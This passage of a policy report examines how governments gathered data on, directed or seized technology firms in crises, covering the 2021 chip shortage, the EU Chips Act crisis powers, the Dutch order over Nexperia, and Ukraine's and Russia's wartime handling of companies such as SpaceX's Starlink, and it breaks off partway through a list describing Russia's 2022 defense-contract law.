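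The White House brought chipmakers and their customers together several times and set up an early-warning system for COVID-19 shutdowns at foreign chip plants. Officials also wanted to know which companies were holding chips and which were going without, but Bloomberg's *White House Weighs Invoking Defense Law to Get Chip-Supply Data* (2021) reported that many companies had refused to hand over business data.

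On September 24, 2021, the Commerce Department published a list of questions for chipmakers and chip buyers, with answers due by November 8. The request grew out of a 100-day supply chain review that President Biden had ordered, according to Baker McKenzie's *Commerce Department Issues Notice of Request for Public Comments* (2021). Answering was voluntary, but Commerce Secretary Raimondo had said the day before that the administration was considering using the Defense Production Act to force companies to disclose their inventories and sales. Forced disclosure is the lightest form of government control, and officials raised it only after months of asking companies for information.

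More than 150 companies replied, including nearly every major chipmaker. The threat probably helped, though some of them might have answered anyway. The main findings were:

- Median demand for the chips that buyers listed was as much as 17 percent higher in 2021 than in 2019.
- Buyers' median stock of the chips that were hardest to get had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than 5.
- Fabs had been running at more than 90 percent of capacity, and the main bottleneck was a lack of fabs.
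- The worst shortages were in older logic chips, analog chips (which manage power and radio signals, for instance) and the optical chips used in sensors.

The inventory figure covers only the chips that buyers named as hardest to find, so it overstates the general shortage. It does show that buyers of those chips had little stock to absorb a disruption. A foreign plant that closed for two or three weeks could stop an American factory that had only a few days' stock.

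Some companies sent nothing, and others gave answers with little detail. The Commerce Department said it was pursuing both groups but did not say how many companies were in each. TSMC replied but said it had disclosed no information about individual customers, which an official would most need to decide who should get its chips.

### Why Washington did not ration chips

In February 2021, Senators Marco Rubio, a Republican, and Chris Coons, a Democrat, asked Biden to invoke the Defense Production Act to address the country's capacity to make semiconductors (Rubio and Coons 2021). Carmakers were interested in a faster remedy, in which the government would redirect existing chips to them. In May a senior official told Reuters that this could hurt other critical industries, mentioning makers of laptops and pacemakers, and called the short-term outlook for using the act "challenging" (Reuters'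 *Facing chips shortage, Biden may shelve blunt tool used in COVID fight* (2021)). Many people in the car industry privately doubted the idea too. There is no sign that the administration ever used the act to allocate chips.

Because the fabs were nearly full, a priority-rated order would mostly have changed which buyers went short of chips. It would also have been very hard to write, because chipmakers sell thousands of different chips and a carmaker usually can't swap one for another without redesigning and retesting the part that uses it. The Commerce Department advised thinking of semiconductors as many products, each with its own supply chain. An order for "car chips" would have been useless, so officials would have had to name particular chips from particular factories.

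Most of those factories were abroad. The United States had only about an eighth of the world's chipmaking capacity, and an American rated order does not legally bind a fab in Taiwan or a packaging plant in Malaysia.

The government also had no overall record of who needed which chips, and neither did the companies. Producers often did not know final demand because orders reached them through several layers of suppliers, and buyers often did not know which factory made their chips. The Commerce Department published its survey results eleven months after the senators wrote their letter. Until then, officials would have had to ration chips largely by guesswork.

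The shortage eased without rationing. Demand for laptops and phones fell in 2022, and fabs added capacity. Carmakers redesigned some parts, and Ford and General Motors made agreements directly with chipmakers instead of leaving the buying to their suppliers. Shortages of some car chips lasted into 2023.

### The CHIPS and Science Act

The shortage's main legacy in the United States was federal subsidies for chip production. When the U.S. Department of Commerce announced the survey results in a press release, *Commerce Semiconductor Data Confirms Urgent Need*, it used them to press Congress for $52 billion to support American chip production. Congress provided the money in the CHIPS and Science Act, which Biden signed in August 2022. The act set aside $39 billion for building and equipping plants and added a 25 percent tax credit. Companies that took the subsidies had to accept limits on expanding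 in China.

Lawmakers proposed subsidies for domestic chipmaking in mid-2020, before the shortage idled car plants, because they were concerned about China and dependence on Taiwan. Congress authorized a program in January 2021 but did not fund it. The idle plants then made it easier to win votes for the funding.

The CHIPS Act gave the government no new power to ration chips in an emergency. But in August 2025 the Trump administration used grants that Intel had not yet received to buy about 10 percent of the company. Congress had approved the subsidies three years earlier, and the shortage had ended well before the purchase.

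### Europe's crisis stage

The EU also subsidized chip plants, and in addition it gave itself emergency powers. The European Union's Chips Act took effect in September 2023. It lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, intervene in the chip market during a "crisis stage". Activating that stage takes several steps:

1. A national authority warns the Commission of a serious risk to chip supplies, or the Commission learns of one by other means.
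2. The Commission calls a meeting of the European Semiconductor Board, on which every member state has a seat. It also consults other countries and asks national authorities how well prepared their most important chip firms are.
3. The Commission assesses whether there is a crisis. Disruption must have caused significant shortages, and these must keep critical sectors from getting or repairing essential products, to the point of serious harm.
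4. If it has "concrete and reliable evidence" of this, the Commission consults the board and may propose activation to the Council, where the member states' ministers vote.
5. The Council decides by qualified majority, which normally means 55 percent of the member states with 65 percent of the EU's population. It can activate the stage for up to 12 months and extend it later.

The Commission can then use three tools.

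| Tool | Whom it binds | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Information demand | Any firm in the chip supply chain | €300,000 |
| Priority-rated order | Plants with a special status under the act, and firms that accepted the duty in return for public money | 1.5% of daily turnover per working day |
| Joint purchasing | Nobody; two or more member states ask the Commission to buy for them | None |

For a chipmaker with sales of €10 billion a year, the penalty for refusing a priority-rated order would be about €410,000 a day. The Commission must treat such orders as a last resort, hear from the firm first and set a fair price. It can't order anything the plant is unable to make. The customer must be in a critical sector, or supply one, and must already have tried to protect itself against the shortage. All the measures end as soon as the crisis stage ends.

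One clause covers competing orders from different governments. A European chip firm that receives a priority-rated order from a foreign government has to tell the Commission. If the order would seriously affect critical sectors, the Commission can require the firm to take European orders as well. This could matter for a company such as GlobalFoundries, an American firm with a large fab in Dresden.

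The shortage that inspired these powers might not have met the test for using them. The critical sectors include transport, energy, health and defense, but not car manufacturing, and long waits for new family cars hardly threaten the transport system. The loss of TSMC's output would fit the test much better. *When Chips Run Short* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Freshfields, concludes that a severe disruption at the dominant maker of leading-edge chips could arguably meet both conditions.

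But the Commission would then have few advanced chips to redirect. The Commission's *Chips Act 2.0* (2026), its proposal for a new version of the law, acknowledges that Europe depends almost entirely on the United States and Asia for the most advanced chips, including AI chips. TSMC's plant in Dresden is designed to make older types of chip. The proposal includes a project to build Europe's first plant combining leading-edge production with advanced packaging, but pilot production might not begin until between 2030 and 2033.

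The proposal dates from June 3, 2026. It keeps the definition of a crisis and the Council's vote, and makes these changes:

- The Commission could demand information, and fine firms for bad answers, as soon as there was an alert. Under the current law it has to wait until the Council has activated the crisis stage.
- Priority-rated orders could go to a wider range of firms, including some that make materials or package chips.
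- Companies would share data through a joint platform that models the supply chain. Joining would be compulsory for some firms with a special status and optional for others, and members would not have to answer the Commission's separate information requests.

Europe is gathering all this data because, like Washington in 2021, it still lacks a clear picture of chip supply chains. The Commission's own evaluation found that the EU knew too little about them to prepare well for a crisis. Orgalim, an industry association, complains in *Chips Act 2 From Crisis to Strategic Vision* that the act's procedures, including the crisis mechanism, are too complex and too slow.

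The proposal was not yet law in early December 2026. Ministers debated it on September 24 (Council of the EU, *Competitiveness Council*, 2026), and the European Committee of the Regions, an advisory body, adopted its opinion on December 2 (*Chips Act 2.0*). The EU's institutions hope to adopt the law by the second quarter of 2027. It would widen the EU's emergency powers, although the Council has apparently never activated the crisis stage needed to use them.

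### How far it resembles losing Taiwan

The shortage was mostly of cheap chips made with old technology. Chipmakers label each generation of technology in nanometers, and many of the scarce chips in the Commerce Department's survey came from the 40- to 250-nanometer generations, compared with 3 or 4 for today's AI chips. Many companies in many countries can make these older chips, yet a rise in demand of less than a fifth, along with some bad luck, still stopped car factories around the world. A Taiwan cutoff would remove most of the supply of advanced chips, and higher prices would do little to restore it for several years. The market's recovery in 2022 and 2023 is therefore weak evidence that governments could safely wait for the market to recover from such a cutoff.

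The practical objections to rationing would also be weaker. Only a few types of AI chip are important, each chip costs thousands of dollars or more, and most are in large data centers with conspicuous electricity use. Because five American companies hold most of the world's AI compute, the US government could ask them what they have and where, and get a usable inventory in weeks. Many of the chips are also in the United States, where a rated order for computing time would have legal force. In 2021, by contrast, officials were mostly dealing with chips that foreign factories had not yet made.

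In a war, redirecting chips would still hurt other users, since hospitals and banks now rent computing from the same companies as the AI labs. In 2021 that objection was a good enough reason to leave the market alone, because the competing users were all civilians and officials had no obvious reason to favor carmakers over medical device makers. Officials would find the choice much easier if one of the users were an army at war.

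## The Dutch government's order over the chipmaker Nexperia, 2025

On September 30, 2025, the Dutch government gave itself a veto over major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chip company. It did so in peacetime, under a 1952 emergency law that no minister had used before. China responded four days later by restricting exports of Nexperia's chips, and some of the company's customers had to stop production. The Netherlands suspended the order after seven weeks, but Nexperia remains split in two.

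### European wafers, Chinese packaging

Nexperia, based in Nijmegen, makes simple, standardized chips. ClickOrlando's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia* (2026) lists headlights, airbags and anti-lock brakes among the car parts that need them. The company began as part of the Dutch electronics firm Philips, and Chinese investors bought it in 2017. Wingtech, an electronics group listed in Shanghai, paid more than 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion) for it between 2018 and 2020, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*. Wingtech's founder, Zhang Xuezheng, became Nexperia's chief executive.

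Nexperia's fabs in Hamburg and Manchester make wafers, which its plants in China, Malaysia and the Philippines cut into chips, package and test. Before the dispute, about 70 percent of shipments came from one plant in Dongguan, China, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*, which includes an interview with the head of the Chinese unit.

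Western governments had worried about Nexperia's ownership for years. Britain had forced the company to sell a chip factory in Newport, Wales, and Germany had excluded it from subsidies, according to *Beantwoording verzoek over tijdslijn* (Karremans, 2025), the official timeline by the economy minister who issued the order. From late 2023 the company and the Dutch ministry discussed ways to ease these worries.

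### Twelve days from first report to order

On September 18, 2025, the ministry received reports that Zhang was moving money, technology and patents to a foreign company outside Nexperia that he controlled and mostly owned. There were also advanced plans to close or shrink Nexperia's European sites once enough had moved. The minister, Vincent Karremans, decided in principle to intervene on September 25 and issued the order five days later, after contacting the prime minister and several cabinet colleagues.

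The Goods Availability Act lets ministers give orders they consider necessary to keep goods available "in preparation for emergencies". An order can forbid or require changes to goods, stop people from using them up, or require the owner to maintain them, according to *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (Kouwenhouven, Saris and Karremans, 2025), an exchange between two members of parliament and the minister. "Goods" include the equipment that makes other goods. Parliament last changed the substance of the act in 2005, and by 2025 had made seven technical updates since then. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) notes that the act sets few criteria and leaves ministers wide discretion.

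The order froze Nexperia's assets, intellectual property, business activities and staffing for up to a year. Mishra (2025) reported in *European vehicle production at risk after Nexperia governance dispute* that Nexperia needed the government's consent to relocate parts of the business or dismiss executives. The minister could block or reverse decisions that might harm the company's production capacity, its know-how or its survival as a European business. Normal production and exports had to continue.

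The order was much less than a seizure. The state took no shares or factories, appointed no managers and did not decide who got the chips. The Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025), a letter to parliament dated November 19, describes the state as a supervisor and rejects reports that it had taken control. On the scale from disclosure to ownership, the order was a negative form of direction, meaning that the minister could tell Nexperia what not to do.

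That also helps explain how quickly Karremans acted. He only had to know what he wanted to stop, and because he was not redirecting chips, he did not need the supply data that American officials had lacked in 2021.

### The court's separate measures

On October 1 several Nexperia directors asked the Enterprise Chamber, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's division for company disputes, to investigate how Zhang was running the business. The court provisionally suspended Zhang the next day. Hennis (2025), in *Nexperia*, writes that the court had never before granted such relief without a hearing. After a hearing on October 6 and 7, the court confirmed the suspension and ordered further measures.

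| | Minister's order | Enterprise Chamber's measures |
|---|---|---|
| Who started it | The minister | Nexperia's own directors |
| Interest protected | Europe's supply of chips | The company |
| What it did | Gave the minister a veto over major changes | Suspended Zhang, appointed a director with a casting vote, put all but one share under an administrator |
| Later history | Suspended in November 2025 | Still in force in late 2026 |

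The court's measures took more control from Wingtech than the minister's order did. Wingtech's holding company still owns the shares but can't vote most of them. Rechtspraak's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, the court's summary of a later ruling, states that the minister's order "plays no role" in the decision.

In practice the order and the court case supported each other. The Dutch state joined the case and backed the directors' requests. A veto is hard to enforce against a chief executive who wants to get around it. Karremans (2025) told parliament in *Beantwoording vragen over de situatie omtrent de ingreep bij Nexperia* that the order relied heavily on cooperation from Nexperia's board, and that suspending Zhang made cooperation more likely.

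### China's export restriction and the shortage

On October 4 Chinese officials told the Dutch government that Nexperia's plants in China would need an export license for their deliveries from that day on. It is hard to tell whether the minister or the court provoked the requirement, since both had already acted. In November Karremans called the order part of the reason, and in December he wrote simply that the order had led to it.

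Karremans stressed that China had imposed a licensing rule, not a ban, but customers didn't know how the licensing would work, and approvals were slow. Chips ran short, and some companies' production lines stopped. Nexperia had a little under 10 percent of its markets, so if 70 percent of its output came from Dongguan, the plant there supplied roughly 7 percent of those markets. As in 2021, manufacturers had little protection against losing even a small share of their supply of a cheap part.

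Nexperia's Dutch and Chinese operations also split. Nexperia has accused its Chinese unit of misappropriating corporate seals, which Chinese companies use to sign documents, and of opening unauthorized bank accounts. The Chinese plants could no longer get wafers from Nexperia's European fabs, and the Dutch headquarters lost the use of the Chinese plants. In November 2025 Nexperia said it had not stopped shipping wafers altogether and was selling some directly to customers, who would have to get them finished elsewhere.

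Karremans had expected the order to reach factories outside the European Union through the headquarters' authority over its subsidiaries. He had also asked Britain and Germany early on to help supervise compliance at the plants there. The Chinese unit had little reason to obey the headquarters in Nijmegen once its local managers, its ultimate owner and the Chinese government all opposed the Dutch measures. Legal control of the parent company had little effect in China without people there who would carry out its instructions.

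### The suspension

Karremans spoke to China's commerce minister on October 21, but the breakthrough came from a deal between the United States and China that did not include the Netherlands. Under the deal, announced on November 1, exports of Nexperia's chips from China would resume, with companies applying for exemptions from the restriction. A Dutch delegation held further talks in Beijing on November 18 and 19.

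On November 19 Karremans suspended the order. He gave three main reasons: China seemed to be approving exports, the court's measures were still in place, and Nexperia showed no sign of continuing the transfers. The suspension removed his veto, but the company still had to tell him if it moved equipment or know-how between its sites.

The news agency Dow Jones initially reported that the Netherlands had handed control of Nexperia back to its Chinese owner, Wingtech. Calatayud and Kirby (2025) corrected the article, *Netherlands Hands Back Control of Chip Maker Nexperia to Chinese Owner*, because the court's measures still kept Wingtech from controlling the company.

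A month later Karremans told parliament that the cabinet was keeping the order in reserve. Under its original terms, the order could remain in force until the end of September 2026 at the latest.

### Two companies by late 2026

Nexperia remained divided after the government lifted the veto. Wingtech was still contesting the court's measures, and each half of the company was replacing what it had lost.

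| | Dutch-led group | Chinese unit |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Fabs in Hamburg and Manchester; packaging in Malaysia and the Philippines | Packaging in Dongguan and Wuxi |
| Lost | Its largest packaging plant | European wafers |
| Replacement | More capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines, and outside manufacturers | Wafers from Chinese manufacturers |

The Chinese unit began looking for other wafers in the last quarter of 2025 and reached trial production in July and August 2026. The unit's head expected its three main product lines to have a fully Chinese supply chain by the end of 2026. The Dutch-led group signed a partnership with the Indian company Tata Electronics. *Nexperia bouwt nieuwe productieketen op in India* (van der Ceelen, 2026) described the partnership as a way to diversify the group's production.

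The split was expensive for both sides. Nexperia recorded $1.18 billion of one-off losses for 2025, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026), and removed five Chinese subsidiaries from its accounts effective October 1, 2025, the day after the order. Its revenue rose 9.3 percent from the previous quarter to $389 million in the third quarter of 2026 (Evertiq's *Nexperia grows revenue for another quarter without its Chinese units* (2026)), but was still about 25 percent below its quarterly average for 2025. Wingtech's revenue fell 93 percent in the first nine months of 2026, and it lost 623 million yuan, compared with a profit of 1.5 billion yuan a year earlier.

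Both sides have also gone to court, and each has mostly won in its own country. In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered a full investigation and kept its measures in place. In May Wingtech sued in Dongguan for 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) and the return of control, and in August the court there froze up to 2.14 billion yuan of assets belonging to Nexperia and its equipment arm. In the Netherlands, Nexperia is seeking about $2 billion from Wingtech, Zhang and the Chinese unit (Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages*, 2026). Wingtech won a smaller Dutch ruling, though, when a court in Arnhem let it question Nexperia's directors under oath about the repayment of a loan (Nieuws.nl's *Nexperia-eigenaar mag bestuurders onder ede verhoren*, 2026).

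On November 11, 2026, the Enterprise Chamber barred Wingtech from obstructing Nexperia's business and ordered it to drop two of its claims in Dongguan. Wingtech says fines could reach €300 million. The ruling also let the court-appointed officials look for investors to take a majority or minority stake. According to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026), Wingtech claims the officials proposed leaving it the Chinese companies and selling control of the rest to outsiders. Wingtech calls this expropriation. The officials deny trying to expropriate Wingtech or preparing to sell a majority stake. Wingtech maintains that the ruling has no legal effect in China.

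The order was temporary and took no property, but it might still end with the owner losing most of the company. That loss would come through the court's measures and the search for new capital, more than a year after the minister suspended the order.

### Was the order justified?

The government defended the order by arguing that Europe would otherwise soon have lost Nexperia's fabs and know-how. Karremans argued that the split between European wafers and Asian packaging protected everyone, because neither side could make finished chips alone. If wafer production had moved to Asia too, Europe would have depended on Asia for both. On this view, a few weeks of shortage were worth accepting to prevent that, and China chose to cause them.

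The court's findings partly support this. In February it found that the company had handled a conflict of interest without due care. It also saw indications that Zhang had changed strategy without internal consultation, stopped honoring agreements with the ministry and restricted the powers of European managers. The court treated these as reasons to investigate. It did not reach a verdict of mismanagement or assess whether the European fabs were about to close. Karremans also overstated the case by calling Nexperia Europe's last producer of older chips. Infineon and others make some too, though not necessarily the same products.

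In written questions (Tweede Kamer, 2025), critics in parliament quoted the act's reference to emergencies and asked which one Karremans had in mind. When another member asked what criteria he had used, he described Zhang's conduct and the risk to chip supplies. His answer may satisfy the act, which covers preparing for emergencies and doesn't require one to exist. But on that reading, a minister could use the act against almost any company that makes something important and plans to move abroad. Karremans called a second use "highly unlikely", but his statement does not bind later ministers.

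Another criticism is that the order interrupted the chip supply it was meant to secure. Karremans replied that the government had considered various scenarios, including China's possible reaction, and had quickly told Beijing that the measure was not directed against China. It is difficult to see why that would have reassured Beijing, since a Chinese owner had just lost control of a company worth billions of dollars.

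Some critics also suspected that the United States was behind the order. Wingtech was already on a US trade blacklist, and on September 29, the day before the order, the United States published a rule extending such restrictions to subsidiaries. Crypto News Navigator's *Court upholds suspension and orders six month probe into Nexperia*, a reposted news story, mentions court documents describing how American officials warned the Dutch government that Zhang would have to leave. Karremans denied that the United States had any role in the decision, and the September reports about Zhang are enough to explain its timing. American pressure could still have made the government more willing to act on those reports.

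The order appears to have helped keep the wafer fabs in Europe, but it did not preserve the mutual dependence Karremans wanted to protect, because the Chinese unit is learning to do without European wafers. More of the packaging will happen in Malaysia, the Philippines and perhaps India, so Europe's remaining supply may be safer from Chinese pressure, but Europe has also lost some of its leverage over China.

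### Headquarters, factories and AI chips

An American order to Nvidia would meet the same obstacle in a Taiwan crisis, since TSMC makes Nvidia's chips. But the obstacle could also help the United States. If the Chinese government gained control of TSMC's headquarters, the managers of the Arizona fabs, backed by the US government, could ignore instructions from headquarters, much as Nexperia's Dongguan plant ignored those from its head office in Nijmegen.

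They would then have to replace whatever the Arizona plants get from Taiwan. Nexperia's Chinese unit took most of a year to get new wafers into trial production, even though its chips are some of the simplest on the market and other manufacturers were ready to help. Replacing TSMC's packaging and engineering support for AI chips would probably take much longer.

China could retaliate against the Netherlands because the two countries were still trading and European carmakers needed deliveries every week. Once a war had cut that trade, a government would have much less to lose by taking control of an enemy-owned chip company, and might go further than vetoing its decisions.

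## Governments and technology firms in the Russia–Ukraine war

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on February 24, 2022 put both governments under far more pressure than the Dutch minister faced over Nexperia. Ukraine took over five industrial companies but left its new drone makers in private hands. Russia banned firms from refusing certain military contracts, but gave its software companies tax breaks and kept many of their staff out of the draft. Ukraine also relied on American technology companies that it could not command. The most important was SpaceX. In late 2026 it was still unclear whether SpaceX's founder, Elon Musk, or the US government decided how Ukraine's army could use the company's satellites.

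### Help from American companies

Hours before the invasion, Microsoft detected destructive software aimed at Ukrainian networks and warned the government. Ukrainian law had kept government data out of public clouds, but parliament had lifted that rule a week earlier. Microsoft and Amazon then helped ministries move their records to data centers abroad, where Russian missiles could not reach them. Amazon sent suitcase-sized storage devices, and by mid-2022 it had moved more than 10 million gigabytes. Palantir, an American data-analysis company, supplied software that combines satellite images, drone video and other reports to help officers find targets. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, later said that it was responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine. (Karp was also trying to sell the software to other armies.)

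The companies gave much of this help for free. They sympathized with Ukraine, and the war was a very public test of their products. The US government also wanted them to help, so nobody had to compel them.

Ukraine had little protection if Washington cut off its access to commercial satellite images. In March 2025 the US government suspended Ukraine's accounts in a program that supplied images from the American company Maxar. Ukraine received the images through Maxar's contract with Washington, so it had no contract of its own to enforce.

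### Who paid for Starlink

SpaceX's Starlink provides internet access through thousands of satellites in low orbit, and users need only a small terminal and electricity. Two days after the invasion began, Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's digital minister, publicly asked SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, for terminals. Musk turned the service on within hours. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Ukraine's army soon depended on Starlink to direct drones, gather intelligence and communicate where there was no other secure network.

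Governments and other donors paid for much of Ukraine's Starlink service, which had looked like a gift from SpaceX. In September 2022 SpaceX asked the Pentagon for funding, saying it could not go on paying for the service, which it expected to cost almost $400 million over the next 12 months. By the company's own figures, outside donors, including the United States and Poland, had paid some or all of the cost of about 85 percent of the terminals and had paid for about 30 percent of the connectivity. When the request became public in October, Musk said SpaceX would keep paying anyway.

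The Pentagon confirmed in June 2023 that it had signed a contract, reportedly worth $23 million, with SpaceX for Starlink service in Ukraine. By 2025 Poland was paying about $50 million a year for Ukraine's Starlink service.

### The refusal near Crimea

In September 2022 Ukraine sent sea drones packed with explosives toward the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. The drones relied on Starlink and lost their connection as they approached. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Elon Musk reported that Musk had told engineers to switch off coverage along the coast. Isaacson then corrected this, saying that coverage there had never been on and that Musk had refused an urgent Ukrainian request to extend it.

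Musk argued that agreeing to Ukraine's request to turn on service in Crimea would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. He also said that US sanctions prevented the company from serving Crimea, and that it would have obeyed an order from President Biden to turn the service on. If so, the Biden administration could have settled the matter quickly. Instead, Musk, a private citizen, decided whether Ukraine could carry out one of its most ambitious attacks, even though the United States was arming it.

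In February 2023 SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had also taken steps to limit Ukraine's use of Starlink to control drones, because it had never meant the service to be a weapon. American officials negotiated with Musk. Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official who called Musk about the funding dispute, later said it had seemed important to treat him like a statesman.

The Pentagon contract and Starshield were supposed to reduce this dependence on one person. Starshield is a version of Starlink that SpaceX developed for military and other government customers. Musk wrote in September 2023 that the US government would own Starshield and the Defense Department would control it.

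### The restrictions of 2026

Russia's army had acquired Starlink terminals too, through third countries and buyers who registered them under other people's names. By the end of 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment, it was attaching them to drones that could hit targets up to 80 kilometers behind the front. Ukraine could not block these terminals itself. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Countering russian drones*, Ukraine's cabinet approved a "whitelist" of authorized terminals, which the ministry would run with SpaceX. Ukraine was then using about 30,000 Starlink systems, according to an estimate in Euromaidan Press' *Can Starlink block Russian drones?* (2026).

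SpaceX also introduced a speed limit to disconnect terminals on fast-moving drones. Mukhina (2026) reported in *Starshield systems are owned and controlled by the US government* that the ordinary service was capped at about 160 kilometers per hour and that anything faster needed Starshield, the military version. Ukrainian military terminals kept working because they had access to Starshield, according to Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026). The limit protected Ukraine from Russian drones early in the year, but it also left Ukraine's fastest drones dependent on Starshield.

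That dependence became a serious problem in October.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| October 9 | At a meeting in Miami, US envoys complain about Ukraine's strikes on Russian oil refineries |
| October 14 | Ukrainian drones begin losing their Starshield connection above 160 km/h |
| October 15 | The threshold falls to 60–80 km/h, then soon rises again |
| October 24 | Ukraine reports stable connections above 400 km/h |
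| November 12 | President Volodymyr Zelensky says the restrictions are back |
| November 27 | Military sources say the limits apply only over Russian-occupied territory |

An interceptor limited to 160 kilometers per hour can't catch Russia's propeller-driven Shahed attack drones from behind, because they cruise at roughly 185. The speed limits also affected Ukrainian attacks. *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories* (Myronyshena, 2026) cites two Ukrainian military sources who said the limits had caused heavy drone losses and forced the military to cancel missions. The affected drones included the FP-2, which can carry 200 kilograms of explosives up to 700 kilometers.

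Ukraine already could not use the Starshield satellite network against targets inside Russia. Zelensky said that partly extending this ban to occupied Ukraine amounted to treating the territory as "not ours" (Hourani, 2026, *Zelensky says Starshield restrictions give Russia more room to attack*).

### Who gave the order?

Accounts of what happened in October differ. Two US officials and a Western official said the order to limit Ukraine's use of Starshield came from inside the White House, according to *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times. They said Defense Department leaders had been told that the service needed to be slowed. President Trump was pressing Ukraine to stop attacking refineries because he blamed the attacks for high energy prices before the midterm elections. Musk also said that the government controlled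 Starshield and that the military or the president decided any limits.

Five days later, CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say* attributed the restrictions to Musk. The Wall Street Journal's sources also said the decision was his, but disagreed with one another about whether he had spoken to Trump beforehand, according to Meduza's *Did Trump know Musk was about to restrict Ukraine’s military Starlink service?* (2026). Trump denied making the decision but said Musk should not be blamed. Vice President JD Vance hinted that the White House had coordinated with Musk, while the secretaries of state and defense denied that the administration was involved, according to ABC News' *Ukraine says Starlink speed limits lifted after a slowdown* (2026).

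Two later events suggest that SpaceX had real discretion. Meduza's *Trump called Elon Musk to ask him to lift restrictions* (2026) reports that Trump phoned Musk to ask him to end the limits. If Trump had controlled Starshield, he could have told the Pentagon to change the setting. Then, on October 25, Carter's *Musk* (2026) reports, Musk said SpaceX had closed a "loophole" that had allowed lethal drone strikes. That sounds like a company enforcing its own terms of use, but it doesn't rule out a White House request. An informal request that everyone could later deny would fit most of the evidence.

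Ukrainian officials could not find out whom to lobby. They called the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon, and were told that the decision was the White House's. Raufoglu later reported in *Ukraine Still Awaiting US Answers On Starlink Restrictions As Lawmakers Demand Probe* that Kyiv was still waiting for answers from the Pentagon and SpaceX. Members of Congress from both parties wanted an investigation.

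Because Ukraine depended on Starlink, it also had to ask permission for its military plans. Its Defense Ministry sought American approval, and more than $1 billion, to use Starlink over Russian territory, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sought Trump’s Approval to Use Starlink on Russian Territory, Zelenskyy Says*. Ukraine had few alternatives. Eutelsat, the main European competitor, had fewer than 1,000 terminals in the country in spring 2025.

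An allied army that used an American AI model through the cloud would be in much the same position. The lab or the US government could limit what the model did and where it worked, and the ally might not know which of them was responsible, whereas both parties were known in Washington's own dispute with Anthropic over military use.

### Ukraine's seizure of five companies

At home, the Ukrainian government had much more power. On November 6, 2022, it took shares in five companies under martial law.

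| Company | Main products | Private owners with major stakes or claims |
|---|---|---|
| Motor Sich | Aircraft and helicopter engines | A Chinese holding company that bought 56% in 2017 |
| Ukrnafta | Oil and gas | Ihor Kolomoisky's companies, about 42% |
| Ukrtatnafta | Refined fuel | Kolomoisky and a partner, about 60% |
| AvtoKrAZ | Heavy trucks | Kostyantyn Zhevago's business group |
| Zaporizhtransformator | Electrical transformers | Konstantin Grigorishin |

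Most of the ownership figures come from UBN's *Strategically important enterprises owned by Ukrainian oligarchs* (2022). The shares became military property under the Defense Ministry's management, and Oleksiy Danilov, the secretary of the National Security and Defense Council, cited "military necessity", according to RFE/RL. He said the owners might get the assets back or receive their value in money after martial law. Babel's *Expropriation of “Ukrnafta” and “Motor Sich” shares into state ownership* reported that the defense minister, Oleksii Reznikov, said this was not nationalization. But it gave the state both ownership and management, which puts it at the strongest end of the scale of control.

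Russia had begun a campaign against Ukraine's power grid the month before, so Ukraine urgently needed transformers and fuel. Its armed forces also needed engines and trucks. BNN Bloomberg (2022) reported that Zelensky told Ukrainians some of the companies "hardly worked" and would now work for defense.

Ownership also strongly influenced which companies the government chose. All five had ties to powerful oligarchs (Safronova 2022). Two weeks before the takeover, Ukrainian security officers had arrested Vyacheslav Bohuslayev, the longtime head of Motor Sich, on suspicion of supplying Russia. The government had already tried to undo the company's sale to Chinese investors, and in 2021 it announced that Motor Sich would return to state ownership. Officials used the war to take a company they already wanted, as Josephus Daniels had done with radio in 1917.

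### Why Ukraine left the drone makers alone

Ukraine's drone industry grew from a handful of manufacturers before the invasion to several hundred by 2025, most of them small private companies. The government had little to seize from them, because a drone workshop has only some benches, 3D printers and imported parts. Its most valuable asset is a team that can change a design within weeks when the Russians learn to jam it. The army could also buy from another company if one failed.

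The Ukrainian government therefore offered companies money and access to the army. In March 2023 it exempted many drone parts from import duty and sales tax, and it later let manufacturers earn profits of up to 25 percent on state contracts. In April 2023 it launched Brave1, a program that gives grants to defense start-ups and helps them test products with military units. Brave1 later opened an online market where units can order equipment directly. Units earn points for strikes confirmed on video and can spend them there on drones, so manufacturers whose drones miss lose orders without any official intervening.

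In 2025 the Defense Ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones, roughly three times as many as the year before.

These companies had less freedom than ordinary private firms. The government effectively barred them from exporting for most of the war, so many had one main customer. Most men of military age could not leave the country, and a company that the government classed as critical could protect some or all of its staff from conscription, which might be worth more than a grant. The government did not need to order drone makers to accept contracts, because losing a contract could mean losing engineers to conscription.

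The government also has battlefield data that AI developers can't easily get elsewhere. OCHI, a Ukrainian system that gathers footage from drone crews, had collected about two million hours of video by late 2024. Developers can use such footage to train software that recognizes vehicles or guides a drone after its radio link fails. In January 2026 Ukraine announced a secure "data room", built with Palantir, where companies can train models on battlefield data, starting with software for intercepting Shahed drones. Fedorov, who had just become defense minister, also promised access for allied countries. Ukraine can thus influence AI companies by controlling access to this data, even though it doesn't control the companies or much of their compute.

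### Russia's law on defense contracts

Russia had long required firms that dominated a market to accept state defense orders. A law that President Vladimir Putin signed on July 14, 2022 went much further. It applies when the government introduces "special economic measures" to support military operations abroad, and it lets officials:

- prevent any company, whoever owns it, from refusing a state defense contract for the operation
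- change the terms of existing contracts
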